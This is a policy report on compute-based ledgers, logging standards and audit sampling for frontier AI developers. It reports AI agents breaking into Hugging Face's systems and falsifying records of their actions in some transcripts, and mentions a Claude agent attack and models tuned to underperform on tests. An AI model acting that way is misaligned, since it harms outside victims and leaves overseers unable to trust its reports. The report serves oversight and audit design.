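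**Fine-tuning another company's model**, meaning training it further for a particular purpose, raises the question of which company is responsible for the original compute. In the EU, the company making the changes takes on a model provider's duties only if the changes use more than a third as much compute as the original training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the model in the first example, that would be about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 315 is less clear. It counts both the original run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model", so on a literal reading a start-up that slightly adjusts a very large open model might have a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who trains such a model using the required computing power, which suggests that the start-up would have to use that much itself. A ledger law should specify in its definitions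 whether a company that fine-tunes a model must count the original compute.

The total normally excludes **inference**, the use of a finished model. This keeps the count simple, but a model can often solve harder problems with more time or better tools. The Commission does count inference that generates training data if the data remain private.

**Splitting a run between affiliates** is a simple way to try to stay below the threshold. One company could carry out the 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and pass the weights to a sister company for the rest of the training. The Commission's rules would prevent this, because they include the compute used to produce any weights that a developer builds on. SB 315 adds up affiliates' revenue, and its definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert. *Practical Principles* would treat affiliates as one developer throughout. None of these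 provisions helps if each affiliate trains a separate model below the threshold and they combine the models only in a finished product. The Forum would count those models separately, as it does a chat model and its safety filter.

### How well compute tracks danger

Legislators chose training compute as the measure when pre-training made up 90% to 99% of it, according to Epoch AI, and more compute reliably produced a stronger model. That link has since weakened. OpenAI probably made o1 by training GPT-4o to reason, using less than 10% more compute. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures, and part of the gain came from giving o1 longer to reason when answering. In September 2025 Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months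 earlier.

Algorithms also become more efficient, so developers can reach the same capability with less compute. A model below a fixed threshold can therefore be more capable each year. But Erben and colleagues note that companies have tended to use the compute they save to train larger models, and Epoch AI still expects frontier capabilities to appear where compute spending is highest.

The objection is weaker against a ledger that covers companies than against rules that apply to one model at a time. If one of OpenAI's earlier models had crossed the threshold, the company would still be covered when it trained a smaller successor, provided that coverage lasted for some years after a qualifying run. The more serious gap is that a new company could reach dangerous capabilities through distillation or better algorithms without ever making a very large training run.

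Lowering the threshold would catch some of these companies, but also many harmless ones. Regulators may want to raise it instead, because they can examine only so many models and because society may adapt to capabilities that once seemed dangerous. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the figure twice a year. They also give the option of tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep the focus on the frontier, but older capabilities would fall out of coverage as the largest runs grew.

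### Revenue, spending and benchmark scores

Legislators could replace compute with another trigger or combine it with one.

| Trigger | Example | Known before training? | Who could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in three US states | Yes, as an estimate | Newcomers with efficient methods |
| Revenue | Over $500 million in SB 315 | Yes, from last year's accounts | Laboratories with rich investors and few sales |
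| Spending on training | At least $100 million a year in ARI's proposal | Roughly, from budgets | Developers with free or subsidised chips |
| Benchmark scores | One of the indicators in the AI Act | No | Developers whose models underperform in tests |
| A regulator's decision | Also in the AI Act | Sometimes | Developers that the regulator hasn't noticed |

Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with risk. A laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very large model for internal use before selling anything. SB 315 still places some duties on such a developer, including incident reports, but not the heavier ones. Spending on training is a better measure of a company's scale, but ARI covers only developers that meet both of its tests, so a developer that stays below either one is not covered.

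Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, are closer than compute to what regulators want to know. But they are available only once there is a model to test, so a ledger that depended on them would start too late to record the first dangerous training run. A developer might also tune a model to score badly.

The EU combines several of these. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The same combination would suit a ledger because a compute threshold would cover most developers automatically, and the regulator could add a newcomer whose models proved unusually capable. ARI wants the regulator to eventually move to a definition based on capabilities, but it doesn't specify the tests.

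### Who can confirm the developer's count

An examiner can begin by checking the developer's figures against each other. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that companies declare the expected dates, compute and computing cluster before a training run starts. If the declared chips could not have produced the declared FLOP in that time, the developer needs to explain the discrepancy.

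A cloud provider that rented out the chips can confirm part of the count. In the first example, its invoice would show 36,000 chips for 90 days, or about 78 million chip-hours. At their peak rate, those chips could have performed 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the run would have crossed 10^26 if they averaged about 36% of that rate. The invoice doesn't show the rate they achieved, so a developer could falsely claim 25% and report only 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The examiner would need the machines' activity logs, or the parameter and token counts, to show that the claim was false.

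Cloud providers also hold data about their customers' workloads that could narrow the estimate. Erben and colleagues think getting this data may require new laws or the providers' cooperation, and they expect some providers to object because of confidentiality. If a developer rented from several providers, none of them would see the whole run, so the office would have to combine their records.

When a developer owns its data centres, there is no outside landlord to ask about its compute use. Erben and colleagues suggest a public register of large clusters and their owners for these cases. Belfield points out that satellite images can show gas turbines and connections to power plants, which makes a very large site hard to hide. Registers and images can show that a company was able to train a large model, but not whether it trained one.

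To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues also propose that cloud providers identify their largest customers, much as banks do, and that regulators look for models that perform far better than their declared compute would predict. Such a gap would justify questions but wouldn't prove that a developer had lied, since distillation or a better algorithm could also explain it. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers at developers and cloud companies, because an employee may know that machines listed as serving customers were in fact training a model.

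## How a voluntary format becomes a legal requirement

A developer above the threshold needs to know what format its ledger must take, but every format published so far is voluntary. To make one compulsory, engineers first have to adapt one company's format so that any developer's software can write it and any examiner's software can read it. Then a legislature, a regulator or a powerful customer has to require it.

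### From one company's format to a common one

If a developer already keeps a good ledger and wants the rest of the industry to use the same format, it begins by publishing the schema. This document defines each field, the values the field may hold and how software encodes them. An outside programmer should be able to write compatible software from the schema alone, and the licence has to let rivals use it for free.

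Other developers then map their own fields to the published ones. The table shows how this might go for an invented second developer.

| Common field | What the second developer records now | What it has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A numeric code | Nothing at source; a lookup table translates the codes |
| Time | Local time, to the minute | Add the time zone and record seconds |
| Actor | An account that several agents share | Give each agent its own account |
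| Authority | Nothing | Start recording which approval covers each action |

Translating existing records is enough only for the first row. The other three require the developer to collect information it doesn't have, which no conversion program can supply for past events. Mapping a company's records to the common format is therefore also an easy early test of their quality.

The next step is to check that the format works between companies. Two teams that share no code write their own software from the schema, and both record the same sample events. If the schema is precise enough, the two programs produce identical hashes, and each can read the other's files. The teams should also test damaged files, since an examiner can't rely on a program that accepts a ledger with a missing entry. The Internet Engineering Task Force similarly requires at least two independent implementations to work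 together before a specification can become a full Internet Standard.

New versions of a format are harder to manage in a ledger than in most software. A company can usually convert old files when a format changes, but converting an old ledger entry would change its hash and break the chain. Each entry must therefore carry a version number, and examiners' software must be able to read every past version for as long as developers have to keep the entries. Under a workable rule, a new version could add optional fields but never change the meaning of an existing field. For changes to compulsory fields, the owner of the format would set a date after which new entries must use the new version.

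Somebody has to own the format and settle disputes about what a field means. If the first developer kept that job, its rivals could reasonably fear changes that suited its own systems. A standards body would be more neutral but slow. A shared auditing office could act faster, but it would be checking compliance with rules it wrote itself. The two could divide the work using the structure that Ojewale and colleagues suggest, with the standards body in charge of the common core and the office in charge of the extra rules for large AI developers.

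### Who can refuse, and what it costs them

A common format becomes binding when refusing it is expensive. The cost depends on who is insisting.

| Route | Who can refuse | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A law or regulation names the format | Only developers outside the law's reach | Fines or an order to stop |
| An EU harmonised standard | Any company, if it can prove compliance another way | The work and uncertainty of proving it |
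| A condition of entering a market | Developers willing to stay out | All revenue from that market |
| Government procurement | Developers that don't need public contracts | Those contracts |
| Insurance | Developers that can bear their own losses | Higher premiums or no cover |
| Cloud contracts | Developers with their own data centres | Finding chips elsewhere |

If a law names a single edition of a format, the rule stays fixed until legislators amend it, and AI agents are likely to change faster than the law. If it names whichever edition is current, a private standards body can change legal duties without a legislative vote. A common compromise is for the law to create the duty and a regulator to adopt each new edition after public consultation.

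A government can require the format through procurement without a new law, because it can choose what it buys. The US government uses a programme called FedRAMP to vet the security of cloud services for federal agencies. A company can ignore FedRAMP's requirements, but it then loses most federal customers for its cloud service. The same approach would work well on AI developers that want defence contracts, but hardly at all on those that sell mainly to consumers.

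Insurers could require a ledger before covering a developer's liability, much as they ask factories to install sprinklers. But the largest developers may be able to do without insurance, and the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer would cover. Cloud providers could refuse to rent out chips for a large training run unless the customer kept a ledger, though Google, Microsoft and Amazon have mixed motives because they also build their own models. Insurers and cloud providers could spread a format among developers that have little against it, but it would probably take a law to make a determined opponent adopt it.

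### The two European drafts on logging

The European Union has gone furthest towards giving a logging standard legal force. It uses harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it must show another way that it complies with the law.

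Two logging standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, are on this path. The first is an international standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The second is a European draft that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one has an annex that links its clauses to the AI Act. That annex allows the European standard to create a presumption of conformity.

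CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that national standards bodies voted on last winter. It requires an organisation to choose which events to log based on the system's risks. An examiner must be able to trace connections between events where this is feasible and the risk calls for it. The organisation's technical documentation must justify its choice of events and the accuracy of its timestamps, and explain what happens if the log runs out of memory. Events that trigger logging include software errors, possible attacks, drift in the model's behaviour and interventions by human overseers. The contents list also has an entry on logging a model's development for audit purposes, which is closer to a developer's ledger than the rest of the draft.

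The draft standard requires each organisation to specify the data structures it uses, so it doesn't create a common format. Its own model of a log entry appears only in an "informative" annex, which nobody has to follow. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association for electrical engineering, notes that the standard imposes no fixed schema. Two companies could both comply and still be unable to read each other's files without documentation. The standard would give a shared office a common list of subjects to ask about, but the office would still need a separate schema.

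CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the text of prEN 18229-1, is closer to the law. A system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee it in use. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must also decide how much traceability the system needs. If a possible harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This is a better rule for accident investigation than a fixed number of months, but it is harder to apply because nobody knows in advance how long a harm will take to appear.

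Neither standard can yet be used to obtain the presumption. According to Smith, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. At that stage, it needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the international text as a 2026 standard but the European version as still a final draft. prEN 18229-1 went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date in its official record.

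prEN 18229-1 is planned for publication on 30 May 2027 and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027. Because prEN 18229-1 relies on the other standard but would appear two weeks before it, at least one of the dates may well change.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also delayed the legal duties that the standards support, which are the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If prEN 18229-1 appears on time, companies will have about six months to adopt it, but if it is late again, they will have to comply with the logging duty without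 it. A company that refuses to comply could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

So far the Commission has cited only one harmonised standard under the AI Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, on quality management. The standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, so companies can't use it to show that their logging is adequate.

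The process has also drawn criticism for being closed. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The same concern would apply to a ledger standard, since the committee that defines an "incident" decides much of what the law will require developers to record.

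### Why Article 12 misses most of what a ledger would record

Article 12 of the AI Act requires only *high-risk* AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, although both drafts describe their subject as "AI systems" in general. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places the duties for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 27, separately from the rules for general-purpose models. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure, not on the amount of compute behind it.

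The agent that found a password while repairing internal software would therefore probably fall outside Article 12, however powerful its model was. If the same developer sold a tool for screening job applicants, Article 12 would require logs of the tool's operation, but not of the original training run or the work of the developer's internal agents. Even where the duty applies, Article 19 sets a minimum retention period of only six months for logs the provider controls.

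Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Digital Omnibus did not delay the separate duties of developers of general-purpose models. These developers must keep technical documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable class, must also assess risks, report serious incidents and protect those models against theft. These duties produce some of the entries a ledger would contain, but not a continuous record of training runs, approvals and agents' actions.

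The Commission has substantial powers over these developers, even though they have no logging duty. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for withholding information as well as for breaking their main duties.

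The Commission could use these powers to demand existing logs, but it would receive them in whatever form the developer had chosen, and it can't inspect records the developer never kept. A harmonised standard could help with both problems, but a research note for the European Parliament reported that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

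The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. At the same pace, a ledger standard requested in January 2027 would appear in June 2030. It might take less time, because engineers could reuse ISO/IEC 24970 and the published designs for tamper-evident logs. Even so, the EU route looks slow for companies whose internal systems change every few months.

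### What American state laws already require

American states have regulated frontier developers directly, so their laws reach the right companies. The laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, which creates a need for good records without prescribing how to keep them.

Illinois comes closest to a ledger law because SB 315 requires a yearly outside audit. But the auditor will have to work from whatever records the developer keeps. Illinois could fix this by amending the law to name a format, or by letting a state agency choose one. A developer that refused to use the format would then fail its audit.

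California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no comparable audit duty. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law's one record-keeping duty requires developers that black out part of a published safety document to keep the full text for five years. It does not cover the logs needed to check whether developers followed the safety practices they described.

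The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. Developers would have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is doubtful whether the duty to keep test records survived those changes. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

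The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would earn $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would cost the same developer $600 million. If a ledger contained evidence of serious misconduct, a developer might well prefer a $1 million fine to handing it over. A ledger law would therefore need penalties that grow with revenue or with each day of refusal.

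### Certificate Transparency: refusal by browsers

The best-known tamper-evident record on the internet became compulsory without any legislature requiring it. When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a signed file confirming that the site belongs to the name in the address bar. Browsers trust many companies, called certificate authorities, to issue these files. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites that was used to spy on people in Iran. Google had never dealt with DigiNotar and had no way to see that it had issued a certificate in Google's name.

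Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs built on Merkle trees. It works in four steps:

1. The certificate authority sends each new certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The website presents the receipts to the browser along with the certificate.
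4. The browser checks the receipts and shows a warning page if they are missing.

Website owners can meanwhile search the logs for certificates they never asked for.

The specification came out in 2013 as a voluntary experiment. Google then made it compulsory in stages. From 2015, its Chrome browser withheld a special mark of trust from the most expensive type of certificate unless the authority that issued it had logged it. In September of that year, the logs showed that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google staff found more after searching the logs for a few minutes, and Symantec then found another 164, plus 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered. Google made Symantec log all its new certificates from June 2016, and extended the rule to every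 authority for certificates issued after April 2018. Apple introduced a similar rule that October.

A certificate authority can still refuse to use the logs, but visitors to its customers' websites would then see a warning page, so few customers would stay. The Symantec case also suggests why outside records matter, since the company's first account of its errors was far from complete.

A website certificate is useless unless browsers accept it, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log every one. AI has no equivalent of the browser. An unlogged training run still produces a working model, and an unlogged agent still repairs software. The nearest equivalent would be a cloud provider that refused to start a large job without a receipt from the ledger. App stores or business customers could also reject models that lacked a receipt, but this would not affect models that a developer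 used only internally.

Certificate Transparency also shows how hard it is to replace a format once everybody depends on it. Engineers published a second version of the specification in 2021, but browsers and log operators largely stayed with the first. Anyone designing a ledger standard should therefore assume that early mistakes in the format will last.

### Electronic logging devices: better records, but no fewer crashes

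To improve lorry drivers' records, the US government took the most direct route and made a fixed format a legal requirement. Federal rules generally limit drivers of goods vehicles to 11 hours at the wheel after 10 hours off duty, because tired drivers crash more. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. In 2012 Congress ordered regulators to require electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and automatically record when the lorry is moving. A driver can correct an entry, but the device keeps the original.

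The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, wrote the technical specification into its own rule. Every device must produce the same kind of output file, so roadside inspectors can read records from any manufacturer's device. Manufacturers certify their own products, and the regulator can remove faulty ones from its approved list. The requirement took effect in December 2017. From April 2018, inspectors could order a driver without a device off the road, so drivers who refused to use one risked losing at least several hours of work. The regulator expected the devices to save 26 lives and prevent 562 injuries a year.

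*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, 2021) tested whether this happened. Most large haulage companies had installed electronic logs before the deadline, while small companies and drivers who owned their own lorries mostly still used paper. Any effect of the requirement should therefore have appeared mainly among the small operators. The paper compared the two groups before and after the deadline, using federal data on roadside inspections and crashes.

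Violations of the hours rules fell sharply among small operators, most of all among drivers with a single lorry. But small operators' crashes did not fall measurably compared with those of large companies, and inspectors recorded more unsafe driving by small operators, particularly speeding. The researchers attribute this to drivers trying to cover the same distance in less time once they could no longer hide extra hours. Many drivers are paid by the mile, so an accurate record of their hours cost them money.

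The study covers only the period soon after the change, and crashes are rare enough that a small improvement could be hard to detect. Large companies also differ from small ones in ways that might have affected their crash rates over the same period. Even so, the finding counts against the view that accurate records improve safety by themselves. The devices worked as intended and compliance with the recorded rule improved, but drivers made up the lost time in a way the devices were not meant to prevent.

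If an AI developer had to record in the ledger every change its agents made to servers but kept the same release dates, its staff might make up the time by running shorter safety tests. The ledger would look better while the models became less safe. A law that made the format compulsory should therefore also require the office to track outcomes that developers don't record themselves, such as break-ins that outside victims report.

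## How entries are sampled and checked

The shared office has to find out whether the entries in developers' ledgers are true and whether any are missing. A large developer could produce millions of entries a year, so examiners can check only a small share by hand. They need to choose those entries in a way the developer can't predict, and use them to draw conclusions about the rest.

### One inspection, step by step

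Suppose the office inspects a developer whose ledger for the last quarter holds 70,000 entries. The developer first commits to the ledger by depositing the final root hash and the number of entries with the office and a second body, which makes any later edit detectable.

The seed, the number from which software generates the random draw, is fixed only after this step. If the developer knew the seed beforehand, it could add harmless entries until the numbering shifted and the awkward ones fell outside the sample. The office shouldn't be free to choose the seed either, because an examiner could then spare a friend. One solution is for the office to pick a secret number and publish its hash before the deposit. After the deposit, it combines the secret number with the winning numbers of a public lottery that it named in advance. The office can't influence the lottery, and the developer can't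 work out the sample without the secret number. The office reveals that number only when its examiners arrive, so that the developer's staff don't have time to tidy up the evidence.

Software then hashes the combined seed with 1, 2, 3 and so on, converts each result into an entry number between 1 and 70,000, and skips repeats. Anyone can later rerun the program and confirm it gives the same list. Experimenters often want a more predictable draw. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit other models, the software draws examples from a fixed seed so that every repetition of an audit uses the same ones. If ledger entries were drawn that way, a developer could prepare for the check.

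The developer now hands over the sampled entries, the evidence behind each one, and proofs that the entries belong to the ledger. A short deadline, perhaps two working days, limits the time for inventing explanations. The office should count an entry as bad if its evidence is missing, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would do better to lose a transcript than to produce it.

Software can check the hashes in seconds, but people have to judge whether each entry is true by comparing it with its evidence. Two examiners should judge some of the same entries separately, since their disagreements give a rough idea of how much each misses.

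Approvals need a different check, because a manager can sign something without understanding it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of research and require the staff responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it would stop until they can. The office could question the people responsible for a few of the approvals it samples in the same way. This would also give examiners some access to staff, which a ledger alone can't provide.

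Finally, the office uses the sample to estimate how many entries in the whole ledger are wrong. If 6 of 300 sampled entries are misstatements, the best estimate is that 2% of the ledger, or 1,400 entries, is wrong. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 4.3%, or about 500 to 3,000 entries. The office should make separate estimates for trivial errors, such as a wrong time zone, and serious ones, such as reporting one copied file when there were forty.

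### How many entries to draw

Often an examiner will find no errors at all, and the office then has to decide how reassuring that is. Let p be the share of bad entries in the ledger. Each draw has a chance of 1 − p of landing on a good entry, so the chance that n draws all land on good ones is:

(1 − p)^n

This is the risk that the sample misses every bad entry. If the office is willing to accept a risk of b, it sets (1 − p)^n equal to b, takes the logarithm of both sides and solves for n:

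n = ln(b) / ln(1 − p)

For a 1% share of bad entries and a 5% risk of missing them all, n is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the office has to draw 299 entries. This method, called discovery sampling, also works for other kinds of audit. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing AI research agents, applies the formula to repeated runs of an agent. For an outcome that occurs in 5% of runs and a 1% risk of missing it, the formula gives 90 runs, and the paper's audits used 96.

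The formula assumes that an examiner recognises every bad entry in the sample. If 1% of entries are bad and examiners recognise only 60% of the bad ones they check, each sampled entry has a 0.6% chance of being recognised as bad. The office must then use 0.006 in the formula instead of 0.01, which increases the sample from 299 entries to 498.

| Share of bad entries | Draws needed if examiners recognise all of them | Draws needed if they recognise 60% |
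|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 49,928 |

*All figures accept a 5% risk of missing every bad entry.*

The size of the ledger hardly matters when the sample is a small part of it, so 299 draws work about as well for 70 million entries as for 70,000. The last row is an exception, because a share of 1 in 10,000 means seven bad entries in a ledger of 70,000. Since the office never draws the same entry twice, about 24,400 draws would be enough for that ledger, though that is still more than a third of it.

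If each entry took two hours to check, which is only a guess, 299 entries would take one examiner about 600 hours. The 29,956 entries in the last row would take about 60,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

A very small sample is weak evidence, even when it is clean. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of AI agents on office tasks, such as correcting the price in a contract. On many tasks the agents did no damage in eight runs, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of damage was 36.9%. With 16 clean runs it was 20.6%. The same calculation for 300 clean ledger entries gives an upper limit of about 1.2%.

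### Why a random sample misses rare events

Suppose that only one of the 70,000 entries is bad, but that it conceals a serious break-in. A sample of 300 has a 300 in 70,000 chance of including it, or 0.43%. To have a 95% chance, the office would need to draw 66,500 entries, which would be almost as much work as checking them all.

Random sampling can therefore estimate how common a fault is, but an office can't rely on it to find a rare, grave event. A clean sample of 299 supports the claim that fewer than 1% of entries are bad. In this ledger, that could still mean up to 700 bad entries, and the formula doesn't measure how serious they are. A 0.43% chance of detection is also a weak deterrent. If the fine for a false entry were $100 million, the expected cost of making one would be $430,000, which a large developer might be willing to pay to hide a scandal.

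Some serious events leave many entries, which makes them easier to find. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder. In a ledger of a million entries that recorded them all, 169 random draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But the examiner might see only one of these actions, which could look harmless by itself. When an examiner finds a suspicious entry, the office should therefore pull the entries around it.

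### Looking harder at the dangerous entries

The simplest remedy is to review every entry in the most dangerous classes, such as incidents, failed safety tests, exceptions to safety rules, and deletions from the ledger. If 900 of the 70,000 entries are in these classes, examiners read all 900 and sample the other 69,100. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has called for a similar approach to serious misbehaviour by agents, including independent investigations of the root causes.

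This remedy depends on who assigns the classes. A developer could label a break-in as a routine agent action, moving it from the group that examiners read in full to one where it has a 0.43% chance of selection. The office should therefore classify entries itself where it can, using software that checks for facts such as an agent acting on a server its permission didn't cover.

Developers may also fail to recognise an incident at the time. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports an incident from January 2026 that Anthropic disclosed only in September. Anthropic had just discovered it, so an office that read every entry marked "incident" that spring would have missed it.

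Examiners should also sample large training runs more heavily, because a hidden fault in a developer's most powerful model could do the most harm. Suppose the largest run produced only 2,000 of the 70,000 entries. An ordinary sample of 300 would include about nine of them. The office could instead draw 300 entries from that run and another 300 from everything else, but it would then have to project each group's errors separately:

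| Group | Entries | Drawn | Bad entries found | Projected bad entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 2,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 40 |
| Everything else | 68,000 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 680 |
| **Total** | 70,000 | 600 | 9 | 720 |

Dividing 9 by 600 would overestimate the error rate at 1.5%, or 1,050 bad entries, because the group with the higher error rate is heavily overrepresented in the sample.

Sampling each group separately also helps when one kind of record far outnumbers the rest. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident received about 1.2 million records of messages between agents, and 87% of these were fragments of files. An ordinary random sample of 300 records would have contained about 262 fragments and fewer than 40 records of all other kinds combined.

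The office can also pick entries because they look odd, which *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) calls strategic sampling. The paper suggests reading transcripts in which an agent solved hard tasks while failing easy ones, or succeeded in suspiciously few steps, which might mean it found an unintended shortcut. Picking entries this way is good for finding problems, but the office can't use these entries to estimate how common problems are, because it chose them for being unusual.

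Software can screen every entry for the same kinds of patterns. If 70 of the 70,000 entries were bad, and an AI screener flagged 80% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones, it would flag about 1,455 entries, of which 56 would be bad. People would have to check the flagged entries, because only about 1 in 26 would be a real problem and a false accusation could be harmful.

They would also have to check some of the unflagged entries, where the other 14 bad ones remain. A random draw of 299 would have only about a 6% chance of finding any of these. But if the screener missed a type of fault that affected 2% of entries, the same draw would almost certainly reveal it.

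To measure how well the screener finds rare faults, the office could falsify copies of genuine entries and mix them into the screener's queue. If the screener caught 80 of 100 copies, its recognition rate for faults of that kind would be about 80%. Real faults might be harder to spot than the ones the office invented.

### Finding events that nobody recorded

Examiners can't use any of these methods to find events missing from the ledger, so they also have to start from other records. They could use at least four kinds, which differ in how detailed they are and how easily the developer could alter them.

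| Record | Who holds it | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster schedule, the log of which jobs ran on which chips | The developer or its cloud provider | A training run with no entry | Work disguised as part of a declared job |
| Network records | The developer, and the operator of any outside system | An agent's unrecorded login or file transfer | Actions within one machine |
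| Electricity use | The power company | Thousands of busy chips that the developer called idle | Anything small |
| Bills | Cloud providers and other suppliers | Rented chips that the ledger doesn't mention | Work on the developer's own machines |

The cluster schedule is probably the most useful of these records, but a developer with its own data centre also controls the schedule. A power company has no obvious reason to falsify its meter readings, though the readings give little detail. The office should therefore use the records together.

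For training runs, the office can add up chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips for a 90-day quarter, or 108 million chip-hours. Its ledger shows a training run on 36,000 chips for the whole quarter, or 77.8 million chip-hours. Serving customers took another 20 million, and repairs and recorded idle time took 4 million. That leaves about 6.2 million chip-hours, or 6% of the total, unexplained.

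If those chips could each perform 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40% of that rate, they could have performed about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is close to the EU's threshold for a whole model, so a gap of 6% is too large to dismiss as rounding. The developer might say the chips were idle. Meter readings can help check this because busy chips use far more electricity than idle ones, but a 6% difference could be hard to separate from changes in the power needed for cooling.

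An agent's login uses too little power to show up on any meter. To find unrecorded logins, examiners can draw connections at random from the network records and look for each one in the ledger. If all 299 connections in a sample have matching entries, the discovery formula again gives the office 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the connections in those records are missing from the ledger.

Investigators used a similar test after the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's records. OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts of agents' work. To check how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from a separate record of messages between the agents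 and searched the transcripts for the actions that produced them. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. When the investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages, they traced 93 to the exact action and another six only to the agent responsible. They couldn't trace the last one. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the activity.

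So a sample of 100 was enough to expose a gap of about 70%, which the investigators might not have noticed by reading the transcripts alone. But both records came from OpenAI, so the test couldn't reveal activity that was missing from both. The test also covered a single incident that had already happened. There seems to be no published check of an AI developer's complete records against its power use or bills.

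The investigation also showed why a transcript can't establish whether an entry is true. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts contained some false records of what the agents had done. All the false records they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. If an examiner only compares a ledger entry with the agent's transcript, the two could match and both be false. A login record kept by the server would be a better check, provided the agent couldn't alter that too.

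### How much a small team can review

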